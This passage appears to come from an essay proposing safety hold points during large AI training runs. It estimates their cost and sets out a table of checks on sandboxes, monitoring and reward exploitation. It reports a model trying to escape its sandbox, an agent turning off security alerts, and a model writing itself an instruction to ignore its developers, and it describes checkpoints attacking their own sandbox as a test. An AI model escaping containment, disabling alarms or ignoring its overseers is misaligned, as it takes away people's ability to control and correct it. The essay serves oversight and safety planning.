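| Start of training | The company commits money, data and a design | Almost everything except the cost |
| First use of real tools | The model can affect other systems | Changes to the weights, but not outside actions |
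| First internal use | Staff give the model real work and data | Access, but not actions or leaks |
| Release as a service | Customers can use or misuse the model | Access, but not past use |
| Release of the weights | Anyone can copy and change the model | Very little |

The start of training is the weakest candidate, because an untrained model can't do anything. It is still a good time to review the data, the security and the plan, since changes cost more later. NASA does much the same at its preliminary design review, years before launch.

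Releasing a model's weights is the step most like a launch, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have saved. The developers of open models in Hoecker's audience therefore have the best reason to copy NASA's final readiness reviews. A company that offers its model only as a service can withdraw it within hours, though it can't undo what customers have already done with the model.

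First internal use is more like a test flight. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of an unreleased model trained to work for long periods without giving up. When the model reached the limits of its sandbox, this persistence sometimes led it to look for a way out. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, and improved the model and its safeguards before letting staff use it again. The limited trial revealed a problem that earlier tests had missed, but the model could have done serious damage before the problem was found.

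To contain hazards, the strictest check should probably come at a model's first use of real tools. Many of the incidents in 2026 began when a model reached live systems during training or testing, before any customer had access. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and the first use of real tools falls within the research stage. A company that reviews models only between stages could miss it, so it needs a hold point within the run.

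### A 90-day run with six hold points

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day run that includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, with six hold points for such checks. Each hold point lasts ten hours, about the time CERN allows for its intensity checklist. If training pauses during every check, the run loses 60 of its 2,160 hours, or 2.8 percent. Completing all the planned training would take another two and a half days.

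With 100,000 processors at $2.50 an hour each, the pauses would account for $15 million of the run's $540 million cost. This is a lot of money but not an unusual loss for a large run. Meta's Llama 3 job lost up to 10 percent of its time to interruptions. Anthropic's six-week delay was about 17 times as long as the six pauses combined.

The team can instead save a checkpoint, test it on separate machines and let training continue. If a check fails, the team returns to the checkpoint it tested and discards up to ten hours of work. With a 10 percent chance of failure at each of the six checks, the expected loss is 6 × 0.1 × 10, or 6 hours, about 0.3 percent of the run. Even if all six checks failed, the team would lose no more than 60 hours, the same as it would lose by pausing every time. However, the developer has to pay for the extra machines.

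A pause limits what the model could do in those ten hours. Ten more hours of pretraining are less than half a percent of the run and add little risk as long as the weights are secure, but a model that practises with tools could take thousands of actions in the same time. A reasonable compromise would be to continue training through two checks during pretraining and pause for the other four, which would add 40 hours, or 1.9 percent, to the run.

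These figures depend heavily on how long each check takes. If each took three days, six pauses would take 432 hours, or 20 percent of the run, and the developer would be under great pressure to skip some. Tests that need human experts, such as those in biology, could easily take that long. The team could then decide whether to resume based on quick automatic tests, and set a separate deadline for the slower ones. Training would stop if the slower results weren't in by that deadline.

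The table gives one possible plan. The developer would have to set the exact limits before the run starts.

| Hold point | What staff check | When training stops |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | Data, settings and recovery from a checkpoint | Staff cannot restore the run or account for a change in settings |
| Late pretraining | Dangerous knowledge, using a copy trained briefly to follow instructions | A score passes its limit and the matching safeguards are not ready |
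| Before reinforcement learning | A random sample of tasks and rewards | Too many rewards are open to exploitation |
| Before the model gets tools | Sandbox, monitoring and the ability to shut down the model | Testers find any route to the internet |
| After the first days with tools | Records of the model's actions and all alerts | An outside contact or a serious alert remains unexplained |
| Late in practice with tools | The same records and tests, compared with the previous check | Cheating or concealment has clearly increased |

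The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends testing the sandbox, after a safety analysis, by letting checkpoints from the run itself attack its barriers. These checkpoints would have nearly the same abilities as the model the sandbox is meant to contain. The alarms also have to be beyond the model's control. Infobae mentions an agent at OpenAI that switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, as covering the alerts too.

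Several people should each sign for what they know best. The engineers who run the cluster can vouch for recovery and settings, the security team for the sandbox, and a separate evaluation team for the model's abilities and behaviour. One named person, whose pay and appraisal do not depend on the run's schedule, should decide whether to resume. Besides the dissenting report, OpenAI's guidelines reportedly give auditors access to the evidence. The same guidelines require a plan for pausing all affected runs if someone discovers a new weakness that could invalidate the safety case, so a signature could lose its validity after later findings.

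If the signatories disagree, training should stay paused while they appeal. NASA sometimes lets a project manager proceed during an appeal, but pausing this run for an extra day would lengthen it by only 1.1 percent.

A test also needs enough tasks to catch rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, a test with 100 tasks has only about a 10 percent chance of showing it. The chance of seeing nothing in *n* tasks is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at about 3,000 tasks. A cluster can run that many short tasks in ten hours. But clean results support a conclusion about real use only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere.

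Some faults are too rare for any hold point to catch. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model added instructions unrelated to its task to its own working notes, including one to ignore messages from its developers. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found 27 such notes and took 22 days to discover the problem. Only monitoring the whole run is likely to catch faults like this, so hold points can't replace that monitoring.

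Strict limits also produce false alarms. Suppose each hold point includes 20 independent tests, each with a 1 percent chance of failing by chance alone. Over six hold points, or 120 tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. The developer should decide in advance how to repeat a failed test, preferably with new tasks and more of them. If each repeat took ten hours, the 1.2 false alarms expected on average would add 12 hours, and the total loss with a pause at every check would rise from 2.8 to 3.3 percent.
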